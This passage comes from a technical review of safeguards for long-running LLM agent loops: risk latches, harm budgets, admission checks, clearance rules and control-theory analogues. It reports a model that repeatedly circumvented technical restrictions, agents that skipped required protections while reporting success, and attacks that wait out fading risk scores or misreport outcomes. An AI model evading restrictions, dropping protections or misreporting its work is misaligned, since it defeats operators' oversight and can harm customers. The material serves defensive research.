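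quiet iterations. With evidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a discount of 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one quiet iteration and to 0.392 after two. Two quiet nights are therefore enough to reopen the gate, whether the loop runs for ten nights or ten thousand. A discount of 0.99 extends the wait to 47 nights, but the wait is still finite and doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the evidence had been 0.7, a single quiet night would have brought the score down to 0.49, so fading would have been no better than forgetting everything overnight.

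Wu and colleagues tested these numbers in 200 attacked runs for each combination of memory and waiting time. The attacker waited for one, two or four quiet iterations before the sensitive task came up:

| Treatment of the risk score | Attack success, 1 quiet iteration | 2 quiet iterations | 4 quiet iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fades by a factor of 0.7 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
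| Latched | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The jump in the middle row follows from the arithmetic, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. A separate test removed the governor but kept the latched score, and the same kind of attack succeeded 97.0% of the time, so remembering a risk score does not prevent attacks by itself.

The latch also depends on the structural flags, so the score still fades if the evidence is suspicious but breaks no fixed rule. An attacker who knows the rules will try to avoid breaking them, then wait for the score to fade.

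### A bound on the number of harms

Let $U$ be the number of unauthorized irreversible actions in a whole run of the outer loop. Wu and colleagues prove that its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[U]\le (B+m-1)+\frac{m}{\delta}$$

$B$ is the governor's budget, and $m$ is the largest number of irreversible actions that can happen in one iteration or between two checks of the budget. $\delta$ is the lowest probability that the arbiter detects an iteration containing an unauthorized action that the recorded rules accept. The bound doesn't depend on the number of iterations. With $B=3$, $m=2$ and $\delta=0.5$, it is $4+4=8$.

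The first 4 is the limit on unauthorized actions that the rules can recognize, such as those outside the declared scope. The governor halts the loop once it has counted three charged actions. At the last check before the halt, the count can be at most two, and at most two more actions can happen before the next check. The total therefore never exceeds four, even if the attacker controls every language model in the system. This limit requires that every irreversible action pass through the gate that counts it and that nothing can lower the count.

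The second 4 depends on an assumed detection rate. It limits the average number of actions that pass every recorded rule but go against the operator's wishes, such as the refunds for bad reviews. If the arbiter detects at least half of the iterations that contain such an action, it takes at most two of these iterations on average to trigger a halt, and each can contain up to two such actions. A single run can exceed this average. With these numbers, the proof allows up to a 12.5% chance of eight or more such actions.

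If $\delta$ were 0.05 instead, the second term would be 40. Nobody has measured $\delta$, and the assumption requires the rate to hold regardless of what has happened before and how the attacker adapts. The closest evidence is a test of 18 attack variants by an attacker who knew how LoopHarness works. Against the most effective variant, LoopHarness countered about 51% of the attempts, or 39% when the checker was the same model as the agent. None of the attacks reached its final goal. These percentages don't estimate $\delta$, because they aren't limited to actions that the rules accept.

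An operator can reduce the dependence on $\delta$ by declaring a narrower scope. For example, narrowing the scope from "refunds to settle complaints" to "refunds for returned orders" lets the rules reject the payments to unhappy reviewers.

A constant bound is still much weaker than a zero bound. Under a bound of eight expected harms, at least one harm can be nearly certain. The constant also applies to only one run of the loop, so if the operator starts a new run with fresh counters every week, the limit for a year is 52 times as high.

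### Counting rounds, actions and losses

Most loops have a simpler limit, a maximum number of iterations. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies loops in which one model writes a draft and another criticizes it. Its stopping procedure ends with an unconditional rule that halts the loop at round $T_{\max}$, and no setting can switch the rule off. The proof that the loop always halts by then is therefore short and holds whatever the drafts contain.

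This theorem proves that the loop stops, but it doesn't rule out harm. A maintenance agent capped at six rounds could delete the customer database in the first round. A cap limits harm only if something else limits what can happen in each round. For example, if a gate allows at most two irreversible actions per round, a cap of 100 rounds limits the total to 200. Caps are mainly a way to control cost, but Shrivastava found that stopping when successive drafts no longer changed in meaning used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality on 60 test questions.

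An engineer needs to know the risk of each attempt to choose a cap on attempts that keeps the probability of harm within a tolerance. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives the largest permissible cap when that risk is constant. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of causing harm and a 9% chance of ending the run harmlessly. With a tolerance of 5%, the agent may make at most six attempts, since the probability of harm is 4.7% after six and 5.2% after seven. The calculation fails if the agent becomes more reckless as its attempts run out. Raising the cap never makes harm less likely, whatever the risks are.

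The governor's budget is more informative than a cap on rounds because it counts suspicious actions, but it counts a €4 refund the same as a €40,000 one. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose weighting each action by the loss that would remain after every attempt to recover it. Trusted software, not the agent, sets this weight. Before an action runs, the software adds its weight to a shared account, or refuses the action if that would put the account over its limit.

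They tested this in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents whose owner would tolerate a total exposure of \$250,000. When a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once, every purchase stayed within its agent's own limit, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times that amount. With the shared budget, the total exposure stayed within \$250,000 in all 300 runs.

The result depends on the prices being correct. When the software charged half the correct amount, the true exposure exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the event that triggered the purchases also made losses harder to recover, that figure was 59%, although the account still showed a safe balance. Overcharging causes a more visible problem, since only 5% of the proposed value went through at four times the correct price.

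A budget also needs a rule for when it refills. In the same simulation, an attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of it through, because the budget refilled each period. The fading risk score has the same weakness. But a budget that never refills will eventually block legitimate work.

### Tests on 200 benchmark tasks

Wu and colleagues arranged 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark with simulated tools, in runs of ten iterations. They tested five families of attack: resubmitting refused work, altering stored memory, misreporting an outcome, waiting for the risk score to fall, and repeating completed work. They targeted each task once with each family, for a total of 1,000 attacked runs.

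Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against the agent with LoopHarness and 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against the baselines, which ranged from no protection to single-task safeguards with a fading risk score or an audit after the run. In the matching runs without an attack, the agent with LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks and the unprotected agent completed 97.4%.

Much of the large gap comes from how the attacks were designed. In every case, the action was an ordinary benchmark task, and only the surrounding records made it a violation. A safeguard that doesn't keep or compare those records has no basis for blocking it. Accordingly, the unprotected agent carried out forbidden tasks about as often as permitted ones. The experiment therefore shows that the records are useful, but it is a weak test of how well the baselines recognize actions that are harmful in themselves.

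Each family also targeted one component. Removing that component raised the family's success rate by 96 to 97.5 percentage points, which confirms that each component works. Real attackers may find a route that none of the five components covers. Wu and colleagues describe this as an evaluation of the controller's rules, not an estimate of how the controller would perform on new tasks.

A second set of attacks, run on tasks kept out of the tuning, left evidence within the episodes. LoopHarness stopped all of them in loops of 5, 10 and 20 iterations. This is better evidence that the method generalizes, but there was less room for improvement because at most 6.2% of these attacks succeeded against the single-task safeguards.

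The queue was easier to handle than a real one because it delivered one scheduled task per iteration, so the intake check never had to choose among dozens of competing issues, some of them hostile. All results come from one random seed and one assignment of models to roles, so they don't show how much the figures would vary with a different seed or assignment.

### The cost of never forgetting

An attacker who can't obtain a payment may try to stop the loop instead. Wu and colleagues tested this with an attacker whose only aim was to set the latch. The rate of full completion was 0% with LoopHarness and 100% with single-task safeguards alone.

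A run counts as fully complete only if none of its tasks is blocked, so the loop may still have done much of its work. But LoopHarness had no authorized way to clear the latch, so the blocked tasks would have stayed blocked however long the run lasted. None of these runs recorded a forced halt by the governor or the memory guard, which would have alerted the operator. For the maintenance company, one issue with a forged signature could leave refunds blocked for weeks before anyone noticed.

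False alarms can have the same effect without an attacker. If a structural flag is raised by mistake in one iteration out of 1,000, a loop that runs once a night has about a 31% chance of latching within a year.

### What a clearance rule needs

Wu and colleagues conclude that clearance should be explicit, authenticated and limited in scope, but don't build a procedure for it. Machine safety offers a starting point. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that stops when someone enters its work area. The stop latches until an operator has removed the cause and acknowledged the stop at a control panel. This follows the "no automatic restart" principle in European machinery standards. The robot's operator can see whether the person has left, but a developer clearing a software latch first has to find out who forged the signature and what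 else that person submitted.

Until then, the loop's triggers have to stay off as well. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an emergency stop revokes the agent's autonomy, refuses new submissions and freezes the scheduled wake-ups until someone deliberately releases them. The stop doesn't interrupt an injection that an instrument has begun. For the maintenance agent, the equivalent is to suspend the nightly schedule and check whether any payments are still in progress.

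The clearance has to come from a person whose identity the software can verify, because otherwise the attacker could write "cleared by finance" in an issue. It should also cover only a specific action. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that control laboratory instruments, ties each signed approval to the exact parameters of a hazardous operation and lets the agent use it only once. For refunds, such an approval would cover one payment of €40 to customer 4417, but not a second payment or a different amount.

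A valid approval can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. In *Faramesh* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions, a human approval changes the recorded state without executing the action. The software then evaluates the action again under all its rules, so a rule against double payments can still block an approved refund if the customer has since received the money another way. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a recheck in scripted cases, where it rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission.

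The same study shows why the software should also record which protections are still missing. An agent whose virus scanner or backup service fails often looks for another way to finish, and may drop the protection. When Ma and colleagues made such services fail, agents went on without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a report of success would have hidden the missing protection. Their remedy keeps a list of requirements separate from the agent's plan. If a backup fails, the backup requirement stays open whichever tool the agent tries next, and changing a file cancels an earlier scan of it. A loop that resumes after a halt needs this list too, or it may continue from the step after the missing backup.

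Clearing a latch shouldn't erase the history behind it or refill the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler keep the ordinary budget unchanged, record each exception in a separate account, and limit how many exceptions the human authority can grant. In their simulation, this let 93% of the work after a burst of purchases go ahead, but it added \$75,000 in exposure that someone had approved and could audit.

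All of these rules rely on a person who looks before approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous command that had replaced an ordinary one. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. Still, the decline over a session suggests that a clearance that is just one more click will offer little protection. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so a rare request that shows the evidence may get closer attention.

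Anthropic's Claude Code also keeps a small safety state. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops relying on the automatic check and asks the user to approve actions. This prevents endless retries, but it gives the decision to a human reviewer, who did worse in the study.

Clearance can work when halts are rare and the reviewer knows the subject. In *HERA* (2026), an agent measures quantum devices. It can't change a safety limit itself, and it returns control to the operator whenever it identifies a safety concern. On one device, it stopped because a leakage current was rising unusually fast, although the voltages were within their limits. The operator judged the leakage acceptable and restored the agent's autonomy.

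### OpenAI's pause and partial restart

A company can also halt the whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had repeatedly found ways around technical restrictions that blocked its goals.

OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions in a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

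Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if the command had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

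This procedure meets several of the requirements for clearance. OpenAI didn't end the pause just because time had passed, it tested its fixes against the original failures, and it restored only part of the access. The evidence is hard to weigh because OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

The monitor's memory is also too short for an outer loop. As the post describes it, the monitor follows the actions within a session, so it could miss the earlier case of customer addresses exported in one task and published in another a week later. Within a session, the user can dismiss the alarm but also wants the work finished, and OpenAI doesn't report how often users dismiss alarms or how often they are right to.

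## Checking a task before the loop may start it

LoopHarness's intake check tests whether a task comes from a credible source and falls within the declared scope. It doesn't test whether the system is in a fit state for the task, or what state the task will leave it in. Carrying out a legitimate request from staff can still delete the last backup the night before a migration. Control engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, because in many machines one control loop sends commands to another.

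### Set-points and reference governors

In an industrial oven, a fast inner loop adjusts the heating to hold the temperature at a set-point, and a slower outer loop chooses the set-point, for instance from a recipe. Even if the inner loop holds every set-point well, it may overshoot when moving from one to another and cause damage.

A reference governor is a piece of software between the two loops. At every time step it does the following:

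1. It takes the requested set-point $r$ and measures the current state of the oven.
2. It uses a model of the inner loop to predict what would happen if the set-point changed to $r$ now and stayed there forever.
3. If the prediction stays within the oven's limits, it passes $r$ on.
4. If not, it moves from the set-point in force, $v_{\text{old}}$, towards $r$ only as far as the limits allow:

$$v=v_{\text{old}}+\kappa\,(r-v_{\text{old}})$$

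Here $\kappa$ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the prediction stays within the limits.

Suppose the oven must never exceed 200 °C, and that it overshoots by 20% of any step it makes from a steady temperature. It is steady at 100 °C when the recipe calls for 190 °C. A direct step would peak at 208 °C. The governor therefore first sets the target to the highest $v$ with $v+0.2\,(v-100)\le 200$, which is about 183 °C. Once the oven has settled there, a step to 190 °C peaks at just over 191 °C, so the governor allows it, and the oven reaches 190 °C a little late.

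If the model is accurate, the governor always has a safe choice. It adopted the old set-point only because the oven could hold it forever, so it can always keep it ($\kappa=0$). The outer loop then cannot push the oven past its limit, no matter how badly the loop is designed.

A governor for tasks can mostly only admit or refuse a request because, unlike a temperature change, a task such as "delete the old backups" has no obvious partial version. It can still apply the same test by predicting where the request leads and requiring that the system could stay there.

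### Ending where the next controller can begin

*Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) describes how to chain controllers that each do only one thing. The robot batted a ball with a paddle, moved it past an obstacle and brought it to rest. Each controller has a region of states from which it succeeds and a smaller region where it leaves the ball. One controller may hand over to another only if its end region lies inside the other's region of success. The engineers build the chain backwards from the final goal. While running, the robot uses the controller closest to that goal among those that would succeed from the current state, so it returns to an earlier controller if the ball is knocked off course.

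This is the condition $E_i\subseteq RA_{i+1}$ from the discussion of task sequences, where $E_i$ is the set of possible end states of task $i$ and $RA_{i+1}$ is the next task's reach-avoid set. It works for the paddle because the engineers had the full set of controllers available. A loop that picks its tasks from future issues doesn't have the full set.

Predictive control can avoid this problem. A predictive controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. As with the switching rules that look ten steps ahead, planning ahead is not enough by itself, because a car that plans two seconds ahead may need three to brake. Engineers call a controller recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step too. They usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a set of states where some simple,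 known controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. For the car, every plan might have to end at a standstill. At the next step, the car can always follow the rest of its old plan and then stay stopped if it finds no better one.

The car doesn't need to know where it will want to go next. It only has to be able to stop.

### The admission check

The same can be done for the outer loop. Let $S$ be a base set, a set of states in which the system can wait without harm and from which the loop can safely take up further work. With the system in state $x$, the loop may start task $i$ only if

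$$x\in RA_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_i\subseteq S$$

The first condition prevents the loop from starting a task that can't succeed from the current state. Meeting this condition only means that a good enough agent could finish without entering the avoid set, so a shield still has to keep the actual agent out of that set during the episode. The second condition covers every way the episode can end, including failure and a halt by the gate.

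If the loop starts in $S$, it is in $S$ between any two tasks, because every admitted task ends there and a refusal changes nothing. This holds for any number of tasks in any order, however the loop came up with them, provided that the predictions are correct and nothing else moves the system out of $S$.

Suppose the maintenance company's server has a 200 GB disk. The customer database takes up 40 GB, three nightly backups take up 40 GB each, and other files take up 20 GB, which leaves 20 GB free. The engineer defines the base set by three requirements: the website passes its tests, no table is locked and no payment is pending, and at least one backup from the last 24 hours has passed a trial restore. The loop finds three issues in the tracker:

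| Proposed task | Can it succeed from here? | Where can it end? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the postcode form | Yes | Edits on a separate branch, live system unchanged | Start |
| Free disk space by deleting the backups | Yes | 140 GB free and no backup | Refuse |
| Migrate the database, keeping the old copy | No, the new copy needs 40 GB | Not examined | Wait |

The admission check rejects the cleanup because of the state it would leave behind, even though the cleanup would lose no customer records. The migration fails the other condition because it has nowhere to write its copy.

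The loop can now propose a smaller cleanup that keeps the newest backup. This cleanup frees 80 GB and ends in the base set, so the loop may start it. That leaves 100 GB free, which is enough for the migration. The smaller cleanup is the closest equivalent to the governor's 183 °C. A language model may well be good at suggesting such reduced tasks, and it doesn't need to be reliable because every suggestion goes through the same check.

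The migration must still meet the second condition wherever the agent stops. If a halt could leave a table locked, the software must release the lock as part of halting, or a recovery script must do so before the episode counts as over.

Waiting can also take the system out of the base set. A backup less than a day old today will be too old tomorrow, so a job outside the loop has to keep making new backups. Refusing is always safe in this scheme, but the loop can get stuck refusing everything until a person steps in.

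For most tasks the engineer can only limit the probability of ending outside $S$, and these small risks still add up from task to task. The loop can reduce the total risk by measuring the real state after every task and stopping when it isn't in $S$. For example, if the loop stops because a backup is missing, someone can make a new one while the original data still exists. The risks that accumulate are then mainly harm during a task and departures from $S$ that the measurement misses.

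### A robot that returns to base

A robot that learns by trial and error needs to end each attempt somewhere it can start the next. Usually a person has to carry it back, because it has run out of battery or got stuck. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that makes the robot return by itself before time runs out.

The filter uses the value function $V(x,t)$ of a reach-avoid problem whose target is the base. In their sign convention, $V$ is zero or positive when the robot can still get back safely in the remaining time. The learning program proposes a control, and the filter replaces it with the closest control $u$ that satisfies

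$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_d\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\;\ge\;-\alpha(V)$$

The left side is the rate at which $V$ changes under the worst disturbance $d$. The function $\alpha$ increases with $V$ and is zero when $V$ is zero. The robot may therefore use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but $V$ may not fall below zero. The robot can explore almost freely early in an episode, and the filter steers it home towards the end.

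In the version where the robot may arrive at any time before the deadline, the proof assumes that the robot can stay safely at the base once it gets there. Begzadić and colleagues consider this assumption easy to meet in practice, since a base is typically something like a docking station.

They tested the filter in a simulation of a cart on a track with a pendulum attached. The program had to learn to swing the pendulum up without running the cart too far to either side or letting the pendulum pass through a forbidden range of angles. By the end of each 15-second episode, the cart had to be almost at rest in a short stretch of the track. The figures are averages over five training runs:

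| Filter | Unsafe episodes during training | Where episodes ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.437% | All over the state space |
| Avoids unsafe states only | 0.563% | Far from the base |
| Returns to base, simulator resets the cart | 0.070% | At or close to the base |
| Returns to base, next episode starts where the last one ended | 0.000% | At or close to the base |

With the filters, the reward over the first ten seconds was close to that of the unfiltered program. The avoidance filter was nearly as safe as the other two, but it would have required someone to fetch the cart after each episode.

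The last row comes closest to an outer loop, because each episode starts in the state where the previous one ended. It is still an easy case, since the cart has four state variables and known equations, and every episode is the same task. The study did not test the filter on hardware, and a policy trained behind the filter still needs it after training.

For a software agent, the countdown could measure remaining tool calls. An agent with 50 calls could leave the base set early in a migration, and the filter would intervene while enough calls remained to restore the old copy and release the lock. Someone would first have to model how many calls this recovery takes and how often it fails.

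### From an issue to a target set

The cart's engineers defined its target and unsafe states as ranges of numbers. But the maintenance loop gets an issue that reads "disk nearly full, please clear out the old backups", which doesn't specify how much free space is enough or what must not happen. Before the check can run, the task needs a target set, an avoid set and a trustworthy source for both.

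A language model can try to translate the issue into a formal description, but a translation with perfect grammar can still describe a different task. The systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this translation step the bottleneck of the whole field and reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations on one benchmark were semantically correct, meaning that they described the same task as the text.

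The figures come from a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Planetarium*. It uses PDDL, the planning domain definition language, in which one file defines the possible actions and another gives the starting situation and goal of a problem. A conventional planning program then works out the steps. The language model has to write the problem file from an English description. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct files from three textbook worlds, such as one where a robot arm stacks blocks.

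Many files can express the same problem, so comparing their text is no use. Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and the facts that connect them. They add to the goal any unstated fact that must be true in every goal state the planner could reach. The translation counts as correct if its graph matches the reference file's graph, ignoring object names.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, without training for the task, wrote files that a planner could read in 96.1% of cases and solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In about seven cases out of ten, a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. Earlier evaluations that only tested whether a plan existed would have counted those cases as successes. According to the review, the 34.2% came from the best model fine-tuned for the task. The range therefore covers two results on one benchmark and is weak evidence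 about the field as a whole.

Both results are also old by the standards of language models, and current models may do much better. The benchmark also doesn't measure exactly what an admission check needs. It is too hard in that a model has to get the starting situation right as well as the goal, whereas the check would measure the starting situation directly. A small error in the goal may also be harmless. The benchmark is too easy in that the descriptions are complete, the worlds contain only a handful of object types, and the file of actions is supplied. The review warns that wrong preconditions and effects can give false assurance, but the supplied file already contains the preconditions and effects, so the benchmark's figures don't measure how well models write them.

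Still, the review found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. According to the review, the best current practice is to let the model ask the user about ambiguities or to break a long requirement into simpler parts. Both reduce errors without eliminating them, and the model can't ask the user when an outer loop runs unattended overnight.

An engineer can make the translation much easier by limiting it to a few types of task. For the maintenance loop, they might write ten types by hand, each with its own target, avoid set and a few blanks, such as the amount of space to free. The model then only has to pick a type and fill in the blanks, and the check refuses any issue that fits none of the ten. The model can still pick the wrong type, but a program can compare "free 80 GB, keep the newest backup" with the state of the disk, and the engineer, rather than the model,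 decides whether backups matter.

### Who may write the avoid set

A mistake in the target set usually wastes effort. The agent frees too little space, or the loop refuses a task it could have done. A mistake in the avoid set is worse, because the check then approves a harmful task and guarantees that it is safe.

If the loop that proposes a task also writes its avoid set, such mistakes become likely even without an attacker. A model that treats backups as clutter after reading the issue about the full disk proposes deleting them and, for the same reason, leaves them out of the avoid set. The check then finds no conflict, because the task and the avoid set share the same mistake. If an attacker wrote the issue, its text can shape both.

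Any training or tuning that rewards completed tasks would also favour leaving things out of the avoid set, because a loop can complete more tasks with a shorter one. An empty avoid set makes every task admissible.

The engineer can prevent this by fixing a common avoid set $B$ before the loop starts and allowing the loop only to add to it:

$$B\subseteq B_i\quad\text{for every task } i$$

A run that stays out of $B_i$ then also stays out of $B$. If the model adds a rule such as "don't touch the address form while the shop is open", the worst that rule can do is block useful work. The loop must also be unable to redefine the base set, because otherwise it could drop the backup requirement. The facts used in the check should also come from a source the agent can't edit. For example, the result of a backup's trial restore should come from the backup system rather than from a note in the agent's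 memory.

The loop can choose the target, as long as the task must also end in the base set. Meeting that condition doesn't establish whether the operator wants the task.

### Contracts between three layers

A position paper from May 2026, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, divides such checks among separate layers. Each layer has a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees, with some probability, if the assumption holds. One layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

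| Layer | What it knows | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the policies and the user's role | The plan does what the caregiver asked, targets only authorized rooms and breaks no policy |
| Operational | An estimate of the current situation from sensors | The robot acts only in conditions for which it has a certificate, and skips any part of the plan that falls outside them |
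| Functional | Position and forces while the robot moves | No collision, limited force, and a correction or a safe stop after any violation |

If a clinical procedure is under way in room 15, the operational layer drops that visit. It can also restrict the robot's actions and limit how long it may act before the next checkpoint. Each layer can pass on numerical limits and forbidden zones. The system applies the tightest limit and all the forbidden zones, so a later layer can add restrictions but can't lift earlier ones. The same rule applies to the fixed avoid set.

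The probabilities combine by the chain rule. If $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer keeps its promise, $p_{O\mid U}$ the probability that the operational layer does so given that the user layer did, and $p_{F\mid OU}$ the corresponding probability for the functional layer, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=p_U\cdot p_{O\mid U}\cdot p_{F\mid OU}$$

With the paper's illustrative values, this is $0.95\times0.94\times0.96\approx0.857$. An engineer who knows only how often each layer succeeds by itself, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, can still add the failure rates to get 0.23. The system is then safe with probability at least 0.77, however the failures are related. A weak layer limits the whole system. If the operational layer's success rate drops to 0.75, this lower bound is only 0.73 even when the other two layers are raised to 0.99.

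One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together to the 0.77 and presents the result, 0.830, as another lower limit, but the same numbers give an exact probability of 0.826. The result is too high because adding the pairwise probabilities overcounts the case where all three layers fail. The exact 0.826 also disagrees with the chain rule's 0.857 for the same event, because the assumed inputs contradict each other. These problems don't affect the chain rule, but the numbers can't serve as estimates of a real robot's safety.

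The title's claim that three layers are structurally required is also weaker than it sounds. The proof assumes that authorization must be settled before the system observes the world. That assumption suits the caregiver's request but not a refund, which the company authorizes only if the payment record shows that the customer paid. The proof also counts any single component that performs the checks in stages as three layers, which makes a counterexample hard to imagine. The claim is still sensible as advice to check each thing as soon as the necessary information exists and to keep the checks separate enough to audit.

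The paper leaves open how to estimate the probabilities. Standard statistics assumes independent observations, but each step of an agent depends on the steps before it, and layers that share a language model may fail together. Developers also have to estimate everything again if they replace the model, which Baheri and Wei's bound does not require. It is unclear how a guarantee should weaken when conditions drift from those the engineers tested. With several agents, someone would have to trace every message back to a person with the authority to send it. The paper also leaves open how to turn a user's intent into something a program can check, so the architecture still has the translation problem. The contracts also do not guarantee that the agent will be useful.

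For an outer loop, the main gap is that no contract in the chain covers the state the robot leaves the building in for the next request. The admission check could close this gap by requiring every task's contract to assume that the task starts in the base set and guarantee that it ends there.

### A gate for new robot policies

Some loops choose experiments and carry forward a new version of a robot's control policy. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) built an outer loop in which a language model decides how to improve a policy, has other agents carry out the training, measures the result and decides whether the new version replaces the current best. That last decision resembles an admission check, but it applies to the outcome of a task instead of the task itself.

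An early campaign showed why the loop needed a strict rule. In the second round, the loop promoted a policy that scored 63% over 100 simulated episodes, against 55% for its predecessor. Over 1,200 episodes, the same policy averaged 56.5%. A loop that compares many versions by noisy scores will tend to pick a lucky one. With 27 versions, the number of rounds in the campaign, the highest score overstates the winner's ability by 9.8 percentage points on average. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch of episodes and stopping at the first positive result raised the rate of false promotions to 16%, about three times the intended rate.

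Yu therefore raised the required lead from 8 to 12 points and tried a sequential test, which stays valid however often the loop checks the data. To compare the rules, he measured eight successive checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run. He applied the rules to the scores on five tasks and kept five others for the final test.

| Rule | Success on the five unseen tasks | Wrong promotions per run |
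|---|---|---|
| Take the final checkpoint | 60.0% | Not applicable |
| Random search | 54.4% | Not applicable |
| Sequential test | 53.9% | 0.067 |
| Lead of 8 points | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| Lead of 12 points | 50.0% | 0.001 |

The strictest gate rarely promoted a version that was no better (about once in a thousand runs), but it also ended up with the worst policy. Taking the last checkpoint without measuring anything beat every rule. Part of the reason is that the five visible tasks ranked the checkpoints differently from the five unseen ones, so extra measurement barely helped. This training run also kept improving to the end, which is the best case for taking the last checkpoint. The gates might have done better in a run that got worse late on, but one simulated training run can't show whether they would.

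An admission check could also use the loop's register of tools, which records the version of the tool that earned each score. When retraining changes a tool, its old score expires, and the tool may not be used in unattended work until the loop has measured it again. Likewise, the check should not rely on a reach-avoid set computed for one version of the migration tool to admit tasks that use the next version. Yu has tested the register's code, but no recorded round of the loop has used it yet.

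Yu states that a statistical gate is not safety certification and that real robots need independent safety interlocks. The gate compares how often two policies complete their tasks, so it will promote a new policy that puts more books on the shelf by swinging the arm faster and closer to people.
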